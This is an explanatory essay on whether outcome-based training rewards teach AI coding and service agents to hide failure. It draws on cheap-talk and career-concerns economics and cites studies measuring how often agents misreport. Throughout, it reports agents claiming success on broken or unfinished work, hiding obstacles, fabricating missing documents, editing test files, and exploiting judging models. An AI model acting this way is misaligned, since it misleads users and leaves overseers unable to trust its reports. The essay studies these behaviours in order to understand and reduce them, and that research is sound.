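# Do rewards for task success teach AI agents to hide failure? What the economics of career concerns predicts

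## Rewards for task success and the economics of looking competent

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. It ends by writing a final report to the person who set the task, which may be the only account of the work that anyone reads. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, and they commonly base the reward on whether the task succeeded. Economists have studied similar arrangements since the early 1980s among managers, advisers and employees, who know more than the boss about how a job went and whose pay and prospects depend on what the boss concludes. Their models predict when these people will tell the truth and in which direction they will otherwise distort it. Much of this theory, but not all, applies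 to AI agents.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a coding agent was trying to repair a plugin that hung when its host program, OpenCode, started. The agent rebuilt the plugin and ran it with a mock client in place of OpenCode, and initialization took 19 milliseconds. The agent had not tried the plugin with OpenCode's actual services, but it told the user that the plugin "should start normally". The user tried it at once, and it hung. Yang and colleagues wrote a report that the agent's records would have supported: initialization with a mock client completed in 19 milliseconds, and startup in OpenCode remains to be checked.

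That agent had not looked. In a harder version of the case, the agent runs the plugin in OpenCode, watches it hang, tries several more repairs and runs out of time. It must still write a final report. It can write that the plugin hangs and that it could not find out why. It can write that it has rebuilt the plugin and that the initialization test passes, which is true but will mislead most readers. Or it can write that the bug is gone. The last two are false success reports because they state or imply that the work is complete when the agent's own record shows that it is not. Which report an agent tends to write depends partly on what earned reward during its training.

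### How training rewards task success

Training starts from tasks whose success a machine can check. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's model developers build these tasks from the public history of software projects. The team takes a change that a project has accepted, separates the repair from its accompanying tests, and restores the code to its state before the repair. It uses a checking script only if the script fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code.

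The agent then works on the task, usually several times. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of agents for visual software engineering, the model makes a group of separate attempts at each task, each in a fresh workspace. The grader (whatever assigns the reward) is a program in this study. It copies the permitted edits into a clean version of the application, rebuilds it and runs the tests. Code earns zero if it does not compile or fails a requirement.

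The update compares the attempts with one another. If two attempts out of eight pass and earn 1, while the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above it and each failing attempt is 0.25 below. Common versions then rescale these numbers by the spread within the group. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that everything the model wrote in a passing attempt becomes slightly more likely and everything it wrote in a failing attempt slightly less likely. In *CUA-SWE*, every token, or word fragment, that the model generates during an attempt receives the same credit, so a good early diagnosis, a pointless detour and the final report all become more likely or all become less likely. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists compilation and test results among the main kinds of reward for software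 work, and within-group comparison among the recent update methods.

Nobody in this loop tells the agent what to put in its report, and the agent need not intend anything. When an economist says that an employee wants a raise, the equivalent for an agent is that training has reinforced whatever raised its reward. The words "pay", "gain" and "incentive" are shorthand for this when applied to AI agents.

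### What the grader misses

A test suite checks only the final state of the code, so a pass/fail reward cannot distinguish between attempts of very different debugging quality, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*. Tests also capture only part of what the user wanted. The Qwen Team found tasks whose tests checked functions unrelated to the written instruction, and tests that required a typographical error in the expected output. Such tests fail correct work. Passing incorrect work is probably worse for honesty, because training then reinforces both the failed repair and the report that presented it as a success.

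When tests alone set the reward, the wording of the final report does not affect it. An agent that leaves the plugin hanging earns the same reward whether or not it admits this. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) says that a single reward for a whole attempt does not inherently favour overclaiming, but plausibly could if successful-looking reports earn reward despite incomplete work. That becomes possible when the grader reads the report, as a human rater or a judging model may do.

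Developers have reasons to use such graders anyway. According to the Qwen Team, tests are cheap and fairly hard to game but check only a small part of what the user wants. Judging models check more of it, but agents learn to exploit them as they become more capable. Expert human review covers what the user wants and is hard to game, but there isn't enough of it for training at scale. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen-AgentWorld, a model meant to predict the output of software tools, learned to exploit its judge by inserting assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. They also cite a test in which stock persuasive answers, written without seeing the task, won less than 1% of the time with one judging model. How much confident wording raises a score therefore depends on the judge.

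### What an evaluator can infer

The agent knows things the evaluator doesn't about how the work went, and sometimes about its own ability, and the evaluator's conclusion determines the agent's reward. In these models, ability is a quality that makes good results more likely, and the evaluator has to infer it because it cannot observe it. Economists also call this the agent's type. The evaluator's initial belief is its prior. Bayesian updating revises that belief when evidence arrives, so that each possibility gains weight in proportion to how probable it made the evidence.

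Suppose half of 100 agents are able and half are weak. Able agents complete a certain kind of task 80% of the time, and weak ones 40% of the time. If each agent tries the task once, 40 able agents and 20 weak ones succeed, so an evaluator who sees a success should put the probability that the agent is able at 40/60, or two thirds. Of the 40 agents that fail, 10 are able, so after a failure the probability is one quarter. Averaged over all 100 agents, the probability is still one half, as it was before the task, so honest evidence helps the evaluator tell able agents from weak ones but doesn't raise its average estimate of the group.

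Now suppose the evaluator sees only the final reports. If it takes them at face value, an agent that failed can raise its standing from one quarter to two thirds by reporting success. If every agent that failed does this, an evaluator that understands it learns nothing from a report of success, and its belief stays at one half for every agent. The 40 agents that misreported still stand higher than they would if the evaluator knew they had failed, but the 60 that succeeded and reported it truthfully have dropped from two thirds to one half.

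An evaluator in an economic model always reaches that last stage, because the model assumes it understands everyone's incentives correctly. A grader in training may never reach it, since a judging model that scores reports in a fixed way can keep giving a reward of two thirds for every report of success even as the reports become uninformative. This is one place where the theory, if anything, understates the problem.

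### Talk that costs nothing

A final report is close to what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the sender cannot prove at the time. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) illustrate the idea with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer, Rayco, considers the two equally likely and has a demanding job and an undemanding one. Rayco gains 1 by putting an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 by putting a less able Sally in the undemanding job, and nothing from a mismatch.

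In one version of the story, Sally also dislikes a mismatch. If able, she gets 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other; if less able, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the other. She has no reason to lie, so she states her ability, Rayco believes her, and she gets the right job. This is an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone and the beliefs fit the strategies. Wolitzky (2024) splits the definition into three conditions in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT. The sender's message must be the best one given how the receiver will respond, the receiver's response must be the best one given its belief, and the belief must follow by Bayes' rule from how the sender actually behaves.

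The arrangement fails if the demanding job pays better, so that a less able Sally also gets 2 from it. She then wants that job whatever her ability and would claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Under Rayco's prior, the undemanding job is worth 1.5 on average and the demanding one 0.5, so it always gives her the undemanding job. An able Sally gets 0 instead of the 2 she would have got if Rayco could believe her, and Rayco averages 1.5 instead of 2.

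Economists call such an outcome a babbling, or uninformative, equilibrium, in which the message is unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores it. Every cheap-talk game has one, because a sender gains nothing by being informative if the receiver ignores the message, and the receiver has no reason to heed a message that is unrelated to the truth. In some games it is the only kind of equilibrium. Wolitzky gives the example of a sender who always wants the same one of two responses. An agent is in that position if its grader can only accept or reject the work and it gains from acceptance whatever the state of the code.

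Asking again does not help much, because the agent can claim success a second time as easily as the first. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that 10 of 10 items were in place and the functional chain was complete. The developer's next message was an error showing that the database lacked a column the feature needed.

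*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the founding paper on cheap talk, analyses the case between full candour and babbling, where the sender wants to exaggerate, but only by a limited amount. One of Wolitzky's numerical examples fits agents well. Suppose that an attempt can be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾ complete, and that the agent does best when the evaluator believes 3/16 more than the truth. If the evaluator believed exact fractions, an agent that had completed nothing would claim a quarter, because that is only 1/16 from its ideal, while the truth is 3/16 away. Exact reports therefore cannot last. Two vague reports, "less than half" and "half or more", can survive if most attempts are ¼ or ¾ complete, because switching from the first to the second would then exaggerate too much to benefit the agent.

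AI developers do have two tools that Rayco lacks. A developer writes the reward rule before training starts, whereas the receiver in a cheap-talk game cannot commit in advance to how it will respond. A developer can also keep a log of the agent's commands and their output, and someone could check the agent's report against it.

### The economists' three distortions

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender cares about what the receiver does next, not about looking able. Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems*, published the same year (1982, republished in 1999), brought reputation for ability into the theory. It examined Eugene Fama's suggestion that managers will behave well without explicit incentive contracts because they worry about their standing in the labour market. Economists now call this incentive career concerns. Holmström found that it works as Fama hoped only under narrow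 assumptions, and that it can create problems of its own. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written for the Nobel prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, gives the best-known implication, that people early in their careers may work too hard, while older people, with less left to prove, tend to slack off.

Two later papers are about opinions rather than effort. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how managers who care about their reputations can rationally copy other managers and ignore their own information. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed why workers conform to a supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's judgement.

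These distortions can look alike to an observer, but they have different causes. A yes-man reports what the evaluator already believes, because his pay depends on agreement. A herding expert reports what people generally expect, or what others have said, because an unusual answer looks like a mistake. An expert who will not admit ignorance guesses, because the guess may be right and saying "I don't know" suggests low ability. An agent working on the hanging plugin might accept the user's mistaken theory of the fault, report a fix because such tasks usually end in one, or name a cause it never isolated.

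The evidence for the theory is mixed even in human workplaces. In a survey of the field, *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, Prendergast (1999) found considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay, less evidence that firms design contracts as the theory predicts, and little progress in distinguishing between plausible theories.

Economists have recently applied these models to AI. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), an agent is rewarded whenever a user delegates a task to it, whatever the outcome, and only concern for its future reputation keeps it from overstating its confidence. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a human rater who compares two chatbots, one informed and one not, each rewarded only for seeming to be the informed one. In most earlier models of reputation, experts slant their reports towards what the listener already believes.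 In the equilibrium that is best for Hörner and Onuchic's rater, however, the informed chatbot tells the truth. This is because the rater can favour the more extreme answer when both fit what the rater knows, which removes the advantage of a safe, moderate guess. If the rater broke such ties at random, the slant towards the expected answer would return.

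## What an outcome reward pays for in the final report

An outcome-based reward depends on whether the grader judges the task a success, not on how the agent did the work. Whether such a reward discourages an honest final report depends on how the grader uses the report. Some graders ignore it, while others treat it as evidence about the work or use it to decide where to look for faults.

### Hidden tests

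The training system in *LEGO-RL* (2026) withholds the tests from the coding agent until grading and undoes any changes the agent has made to the test files. Before adding such defences, its developers found that agents edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% and read the project's version history, which can contain the accepted repair, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%.

A reward from hidden tests does not depend on the agent's report, so on average it pushes reports neither towards honesty nor away from it. Once the agent has finished the code and is about to write its report, the tests will give the same result whatever it writes. A truthful report and a false one written from that point therefore receive the same credit or blame, and over many attempts the updates cancel out. This holds even though training often credits every word of an attempt equally and passing attempts tend to end with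 announcements of success. Chance may still move the wording one way or the other, but the agent's reports will mostly follow habits from the rest of its training, which may include tasks with other kinds of grader.

An outcome reward does discourage an agent from admitting failure when it could keep working. Suppose the agent has time left and one more idea, with a 2% chance of working. If it stops and says that it is stuck, it earns 0. If it tries the idea, it earns 0.02 on average. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that when only success earns reward, a safe fallback is always worse than a long shot, even though the long shot can do harm by corrupting a database or shipping broken code. Hidden tests therefore teach an agent to keep trying, but they do not teach it to lie about how the attempt ended.

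### Graders who read the report

Many tasks people give agents, such as research summaries and loosely specified redesigns, have no decisive test, so a person or a judging model has to read the result. Confident closing messages sway some graders, so a confident claim can raise the reward. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two Anthropic models that have since been superseded. Both tended to skip the harder parts of large tasks and then present the tasks as finished. The essay tentatively suggests that training on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded agents for leaving out the parts where failure would show, and for not mentioning the omission. The suggestion comes from someone who used the models but did not train them. Yang and colleagues cite a similar suggestion, that current rewards favour correct code and answers that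 sound complete, while faithful self-reports are harder to measure.

A report can also affect the reward by influencing where the grader looks, even if it persuades no one. Redwood Research found that reviewing agents missed cheating much more often unless their instructions told them to look for it and described the kind of cheating. In one case, several agents worked in parallel to raise a score, and another agent merged their approaches and described the differences. One approach was a blatant cheat, but the merging agent did not draw attention to this. It said so immediately when asked, but by then the user had wasted time having it tune the merged version.

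The same could happen with the plugin. Suppose the grader has seen the initialization test pass and has ten minutes left. If the report mentions only the test, the grader might not try the plugin in OpenCode, but if the report says that the plugin hangs there, the grader will try it and see it hang. Unless the grader rewards the admission, the agent loses any reward it would have earned when the grader missed the fault.

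### When claiming success pays better than admitting failure

A short calculation covers both situations. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that its work is correct. For a trained model, p can stand for the share of similar-looking attempts that are correct. A claim of success earns 1 if the grader accepts it. If the work is faulty, the grader catches the fault with probability d, and the agent loses L for a false claim that is caught. An admission of failure earns a.

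A claim of success goes wrong only if the work is faulty and the grader notices, which happens with probability d(1 − p). The agent then misses the 1 it would have earned and pays L as well. On average, claiming success earns

1 − (1 + L)d(1 − p).

The agent does better to claim success if this exceeds a, which is to say if

p > 1 − (1 − a) / ((1 + L)d).

Under a plain pass/fail reward, a and L are both 0, and the threshold is 1 − 1/d, which is never above 0. So unless the grader catches every fault, the agent's best strategy is to claim success even when it knows the work is broken.

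Rewarding admissions of failure changes this only if the reward is large enough. Suppose the grader catches 60% of faulty work and gives a reward of 0.2 for an admission. If the agent claims success on work it knows is broken, the grader still accepts the claim 40% of the time, so the average reward is 0.4, twice the reward for an admission. The threshold is −1/3, and the agent still always claims success. Adding a penalty of 1 for a caught false claim lowers that average reward to −0.2 and raises the threshold to 1/3. The agent then admits failure whenever it thinks its work has less than a one-in-three chance of being correct.

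| Chance of catching a fault (d) | Payment for an admission (a) | Penalty for a caught false claim (L) | The agent claims success if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | always |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | always |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | p is above 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | p is above 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 | p is above 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | always |

A heavy penalty can also make the agent report failure on work that is probably right, and at L = 4 it does so when the work is 70% likely to be right. A weak check is probably the worse problem, because only a very large penalty can make up for it. If the grader catches one fault in ten and gives no reward for admitting failure, the penalty must exceed 9 before an agent with broken work gains by admitting it. If the grader never catches a fault (d = 0), no penalty makes a difference, because the grader never applies it. Persuasive wording can also lower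 d. If a confident tone makes a judging model half as likely to notice a fault, d falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and without a penalty the expected reward for a false claim rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) ran what may be the closest test of this rule. They showed small language models Python functions, half of them with a planted bug, and asked whether each function was correct. The answer "correct" earned a fixed reward, b, without any check. The answer "buggy" earned r, but only if the model also gave an input on which a checker confirmed that the function failed. On a buggy function, the false answer therefore always earned b, while the honest answer earned, on average, r multiplied by the model's success rate at finding such inputs. This is the rule above with d = 0, so the models should stay honest if the honest answer's average reward is larger than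 b.

They tried seven conditions, most of them on logic puzzles, and no training run that started with a ratio above 1 between the two rewards ended in collapse. In the collapsed runs closest to the threshold, at most 3% of the models' verdicts were honest by the end. The threshold also applies when the guaranteed reward goes to "I don't know". In a condition with school mathematics that used this reward, the models that collapsed ended up falsely claiming ignorance.

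Raising the reward for bad news too far did not work either. After training at a ratio of 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%. They got no reward for calling a correct program buggy, since no input could expose a bug that was not there, but the habit of reporting bugs carried over from the programs that did have them.

Models were more likely to stay or become honest again when the reward depended on the quality of the honest answer. Bottman and Oblomkov compared runs in which the checker rewarded only valid evidence with runs in which the honest verdict was rewarded at random, at the same average rate as at the start. In nine matched pairs that started below the threshold, five of the checked runs stayed or became honest again because the models got better at producing the evidence, while all nine random-reward runs collapsed.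 The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and many of the results rest on one or two runs, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to large agents.

Training may also fail to find the behaviour that a sensible reward rule favours. Arora and colleagues rewarded an agent with 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error. This is the rule above with a perfect check and no penalty, so the agent should attempt the task if p is greater than c. In their maze, the agent could look for the goal or walk to an easily reached safe square. For every value of c they tested from 0.3 upwards, standard training soon produced an agent that always went to the safe square. At 0.1, the agent almost entirely stopped using the safe square. They attribute this to the training updates, which shrink towards zero once the agent nearly always does the same thing, so that it cannot easily change back.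 On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a training objective that avoids this shrinkage cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points.

### Promises that a labour market cannot keep

In these experiments the researchers chose the payments and kept to them, whereas Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* assumes that no contract can tie pay to results. Employers pay the manager in advance, and competition among them sets each wage equal to the output they expect from him, given his record. The manager works harder in order to look talented, but employers know this and allow for the extra work when they judge his talent, so they are not misled. He still cannot stop, because they would attribute the drop in output to a lack of talent.

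An employer who wants to hear about failures might promise to treat an admitted failure like a success. In the earlier example of able and weak agents, the evaluator put the probability that an agent was able at two thirds after a success and one quarter after a failure. If pay follows that belief, an employee who admits failure earns less despite the promise. An employee who foresees this has no reason to trust the employer.

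A trainer can keep such a promise by writing a rule that gives an accurate admission a reward of 0.5. A program will apply the rule whatever the trainer has come to think of the model. Economists call this power commitment, and it matters for nearly all the theory of reputation. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), for example, models an expert whose payoff depends entirely on how accurate an evaluator comes to believe she is. It proves that, except in special cases, she cannot truthfully report everything she knows in equilibrium, even though the evaluator later learns the truth. The proof assumes that the evaluator draws the best inference it can and that the expert cares only about that inference. A trainer can reward the report itself instead of basing the reward on its opinion of the model, so the theorem need not apply.

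Some employers can write contracts but cannot stop the market from forming opinions. *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* finds that the best contract for them takes account of the total incentive from explicit pay and reputation. A developer who knows that raters favour confident reports could likewise set the reward for admitting failure high enough to offset that preference.

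A trainer can also change the rule partway through training. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on logic puzzles at a generous ratio of 3 for 100 steps, then cut the ratio to 0.95, slightly below the original threshold. The model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps, while models trained at 0.95 from the start fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering. The generous phase helped mainly because the model got better at proving its honest answers. An employee who expected the cut might have behaved differently from the start, but this small model responded to whatever the current rule rewarded.

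However, commitment gives a trainer no information about the work. The trainer can promise a large penalty for false claims, but can impose it only after discovering that a claim was false. The results about reputation also still apply wherever rewards depend on impressions. A developer may be committed to rewarding an agent by whatever score a judging model assigns, but that score, like a human rating, is still an impression of the report.

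In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) model how an AI agent can settle into agreeing with users who are wrong. The agent does what looks best under its own, possibly mistaken, model of the world and learns from the feedback its choices produce. If that feedback does not separate approval from accuracy, the agent takes approval for agreeing as a sign that it was right. They also argue that safe behaviour depends on the agent's built-in assumptions rather than on the size of rewards. That seems too strong as a general claim, since changing the rewards in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments was enough to turn honest models into bluffing ones.

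Impressions also matter after training. Companies choose among training methods partly by how well the resulting models behave in use, and Redwood Research warns that this favours models that game their training without showing it in ordinary work. A version that admits fewer failures may look more capable. Users then choose among agents. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) define an AI agent's reputation as the belief about its type, updated on its past results, reviews, benchmark scores and certificates. They note that benchmarks and word of mouth already give language-model agents such reputations. Nobody in this market has committed to rewarding an honest failure, so here the agent, or at least the company that sells it, is much closer to Holmström's manager.

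### Behaviour without a motive

A trained model has no career and need not want anything. Holmström's manager works hard today because he expects to earn wages for years. The agent's attempt at the plugin ends with its report, and looking able in that attempt doesn't increase its reward in later ones. This is a good objection to applying part of the theory to training. Holmström's predictions about young and old workers should not carry over without further argument, because nothing in a single graded attempt corresponds to growing older with less left to prove.

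The claim-or-admit rule compares the rewards for two reports within one attempt, so it does not depend on a career. It also does not depend on a motive. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that influence its behavior. If false assurances raise the reward, a pattern that adds them to reports on faulty work will gain influence, even if nothing in the model resembles a wish to deceive.

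Before training their bluffing models, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the two kinds of logic puzzle apart. After training, ten models had nearly stopped giving the honest verdict, but the same probe still ranked a random pair of puzzles correctly between 92% and 99% of the time. The distinction was still available in these models, but they no longer reported it. A three-billion-parameter model reached this state through a few dozen updates that favoured the higher-reward answer, which gives little reason to think it had a plan.

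The motive starts to matter once the agent leaves training, because very different motives can earn the same reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an agent that pursues reward itself, an agent that earns reward so that training will leave its long-term aim in place, and an agent with a collection of habits that each work on one sort of task. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment. The agent that pursues reward might report failures faithfully to a user who obviously checks everything. The agent with a collection of habits might be candid about code that has tests but oversell a research summary, even to a user who has asked it not to.

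Observers disagree about which of these best describes current agents. Redwood Research describes a fairly general tendency to seek apparent success, made up largely of such habits. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* interprets the same observations as closer to a reflex, because the overselling continues even when the user plainly dislikes it. But in Redwood Research's account, agents that had to get past a checklist or a reviewer before finishing a task cited time constraints that did not exist, which looks more like a flexible search for a way out than a reflex. Yet as soon as the user asked directly, the same agents usually admitted that they had not finished, which an agent intent on appearing successful would have little reason to do.

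An experiment could help separate these explanations. Developers sometimes run honest tests, in which they credibly offer a model a high reward for behaviour they would normally discourage and see whether it accepts. For final reports, they could truthfully tell the agent that admitting failure will bring a higher reward than claiming success. An agent that pursues reward should change its report at once, while one acting on reflex should not.

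## How often agents report failed work as done

Researchers can count false success reports without knowing why agents make them, because an agent's log shows what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, a team led by Tara Research gave agents folders of files to review and compared each final report with the log. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship, a planning brief, a security audit and an infrastructure review. The tools all work, and every folder fits into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so an agent can read everything. The prompt also includes a request to report how the agent scoped its review.

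### Checking a claim against the log

To check an agent's claim to have reviewed everything, a program finds the lines that occur in only one file and searches for them in the output of the agent's commands. If one such line appears, the program counts the file it came from as touched. This test is generous, since an agent that sees one line of a long file gets credit for the whole file. The program also counts reading done by subagents, which are helpers that some agents use for part of the work.

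A judging model then receives the list of untouched files, the agent's closing message and any report it saved. It decides whether the agent admitted the gap, did not mention it or claimed a complete review. The program has already established what the agent did, so the judge only has to assess the agent's account of it.

Twelve models made 1,140 attempts at a file review. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. It admitted this 152 times, kept quiet about it 213 times and claimed a complete review 409 times. Counting both silence and false claims as misleading, agents misled in 80.4% of incomplete reviews and 54.6% of all reviews. The misleading share of incomplete reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. Opus 5 never kept quiet but falsely claimed a full review 36 times, while Grok 4.6 made 8 such claims and kept quiet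 54 times.

The researchers planted defects in the files and recorded which lines an agent must read to find each one. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed more, 76.8%, perhaps partly because admissions were relatively common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But their users knew that the review had gaps, whereas users who read a false claim of full review had no reason to check again.

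These rates may not be typical of all agent work. The researchers made the folders large and scattered the evidence across files because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### When the database disagrees

Leaving a file unread is a fairly mild failure, and the review may still be good. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied attempts in which the task itself failed. Nearly half of these attempts came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. After each conversation, a program compares the company's database with what it should contain. In a typical false success, the agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686 to their card, but the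 database has no record of a refund.

Advani sorted the closing messages from 1,730 failures by eight families of models according to their wording. Human review of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them. About 36% of the failures ended in a claim of success, and 44% ended in an admission, a question or a transfer to a human. The rest were ambiguous. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, did so in 79%. In its reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often explained why the requested action should have worked but did not check whether it had.

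The share was close to half in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani offers this as an observation only, because there was just one such setting and it produced only 15 false claims. The claim-or-admit rule predicts a lower share when detection is more likely. The difference may also have a simpler explanation, because a customer who can see that the phone still doesn't work can tell the agent before it writes its closing message.

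Advani found a higher rate on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate personal apps such as email, payments and music. These agents finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed attempts that had a record. The models, which include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are now old. The figure also leaves out attempts that ended without a record and two agent designs that recorded success every time they finished. Agents falsely claimed success in 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. They can still make more false claims overall on hard tasks because they fail those more often.

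### Why judging models accept the claims

Advani also tested whether five judging models could catch the false successes on tau2-bench. A judge's AUROC score is how often it rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 50%. The best judge scored 64%, and none did better even when given the full task specification, which the agents had not seen.

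The judges did worse than guessing when both attempts had failed and only one agent had admitted it. In roughly 70% to 82% of these pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt, they rated the attempt with the admission as more likely to have failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored attempts with confident closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion than attempts with honest ones, regardless of the outcome. A developer who used one of these judges as a grader would penalize honest reports, probably without intending to.

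The judges improved only a little when Advani removed the closing messages, so confident wording can explain only part of their errors. On AppWorld, they saw only the agent's sequence of commands, and they tended to take a long, complicated sequence as a sign of success even if none of the commands changed anything. Reminding GPT-4o that read-only commands cannot complete a task that requires changes raised its score from 39% to 54%, barely above chance.

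Simple statistical classifiers could learn to detect false successes from labelled examples, scoring about 83% on tau2-bench and 95% on AppWorld. If a company had people review the most suspicious tenth of the customer-service attempts, they would find 72% of the false successes using a classifier's ranking and 13% using the best judge's. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. When Advani rewrote honest closing messages in a confident style, the verdicts of both classifiers and judges changed in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

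### Impossible tasks

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law, and used one of five obstacles to stop agents from doing each task as asked. They then counted how often agents built on 11 models hid the problem from the user.

| Obstacle | Agents hid it, average of 11 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
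| The tool for reading the file does not work | 63% | 28% to 98% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | 76% | 55% to 90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is in the same folder | 54% | 3% to 90% |
| No tool can download the document | 72% | 30% to 98% |
| The document does not exist | about 60% | 0% to 83% |

In the third row, an agent counts as hiding the problem if it answers from the similar file without mentioning the switch. When the requested file did not exist, agents fabricated a document in about 45% of attempts, and some then analysed it as if they had downloaded it. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that the content was made up, even inside the fabricated file.

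Some logs show that the agent had the relevant fact before it wrote the report. One agent searched for a patient's dose of the drug Xarelto, logged "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose.

Many of the prompts required an answer in a strict format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to say that the file would not open. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the share of attempts in which the models hid the problem fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. The strict format therefore explains a good part of the measured rate, but the models still often hid the problem without it.

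### Is the rate falling?

Developers publish some figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes an evaluation in which a model summarizes a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

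That is a large improvement, but on OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews, or 75%. It probably did better on Anthropic's test because the failing tests are part of the session that it summarizes. In a long file review, nothing alerts the agent to a file it hasn't opened, so it has to keep track of this itself.

OpenAI's models also misled users in new tests after training meant to prevent it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* recounts that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after this change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. GPT-5's system card also describes training against deception. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5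 always disclosed that a document did not exist, but hid that the file reader was broken in 63% of attempts.

So the rate has fallen sharply where the failure is easy to see, but there is much less sign of a fall where the agent has to discover it. On OverclaimBench, the more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were about as likely as the weaker ones to mislead the user after an incomplete review. None of these measurements covers the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In April 2026 Redwood Research estimated about a 70% chance that overselling and similar behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. Redwood was less confident about overselling than about agents stopping early, and its forecast excluded work that even experts struggle to check.

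Other recent evidence on honesty is mixed. Anthropic's September 2026 card describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, but this concerns false statements that it makes knowingly because it was instructed to. Test results are also becoming harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2's internal awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. The card gives little indication of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, so a low rate of false reports in a test may not carry over to ordinary work.

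### Evidence that incentives are responsible

Redwood Research, whose essay calls this behaviour apparent-success-seeking, thinks the most likely cause is how hard-to-check tasks are graded. The evidence is one researcher's experiences, but they are quite specific. In one case, Opus 4.5 was supposed to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. It added asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The agent's report described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When the researcher asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

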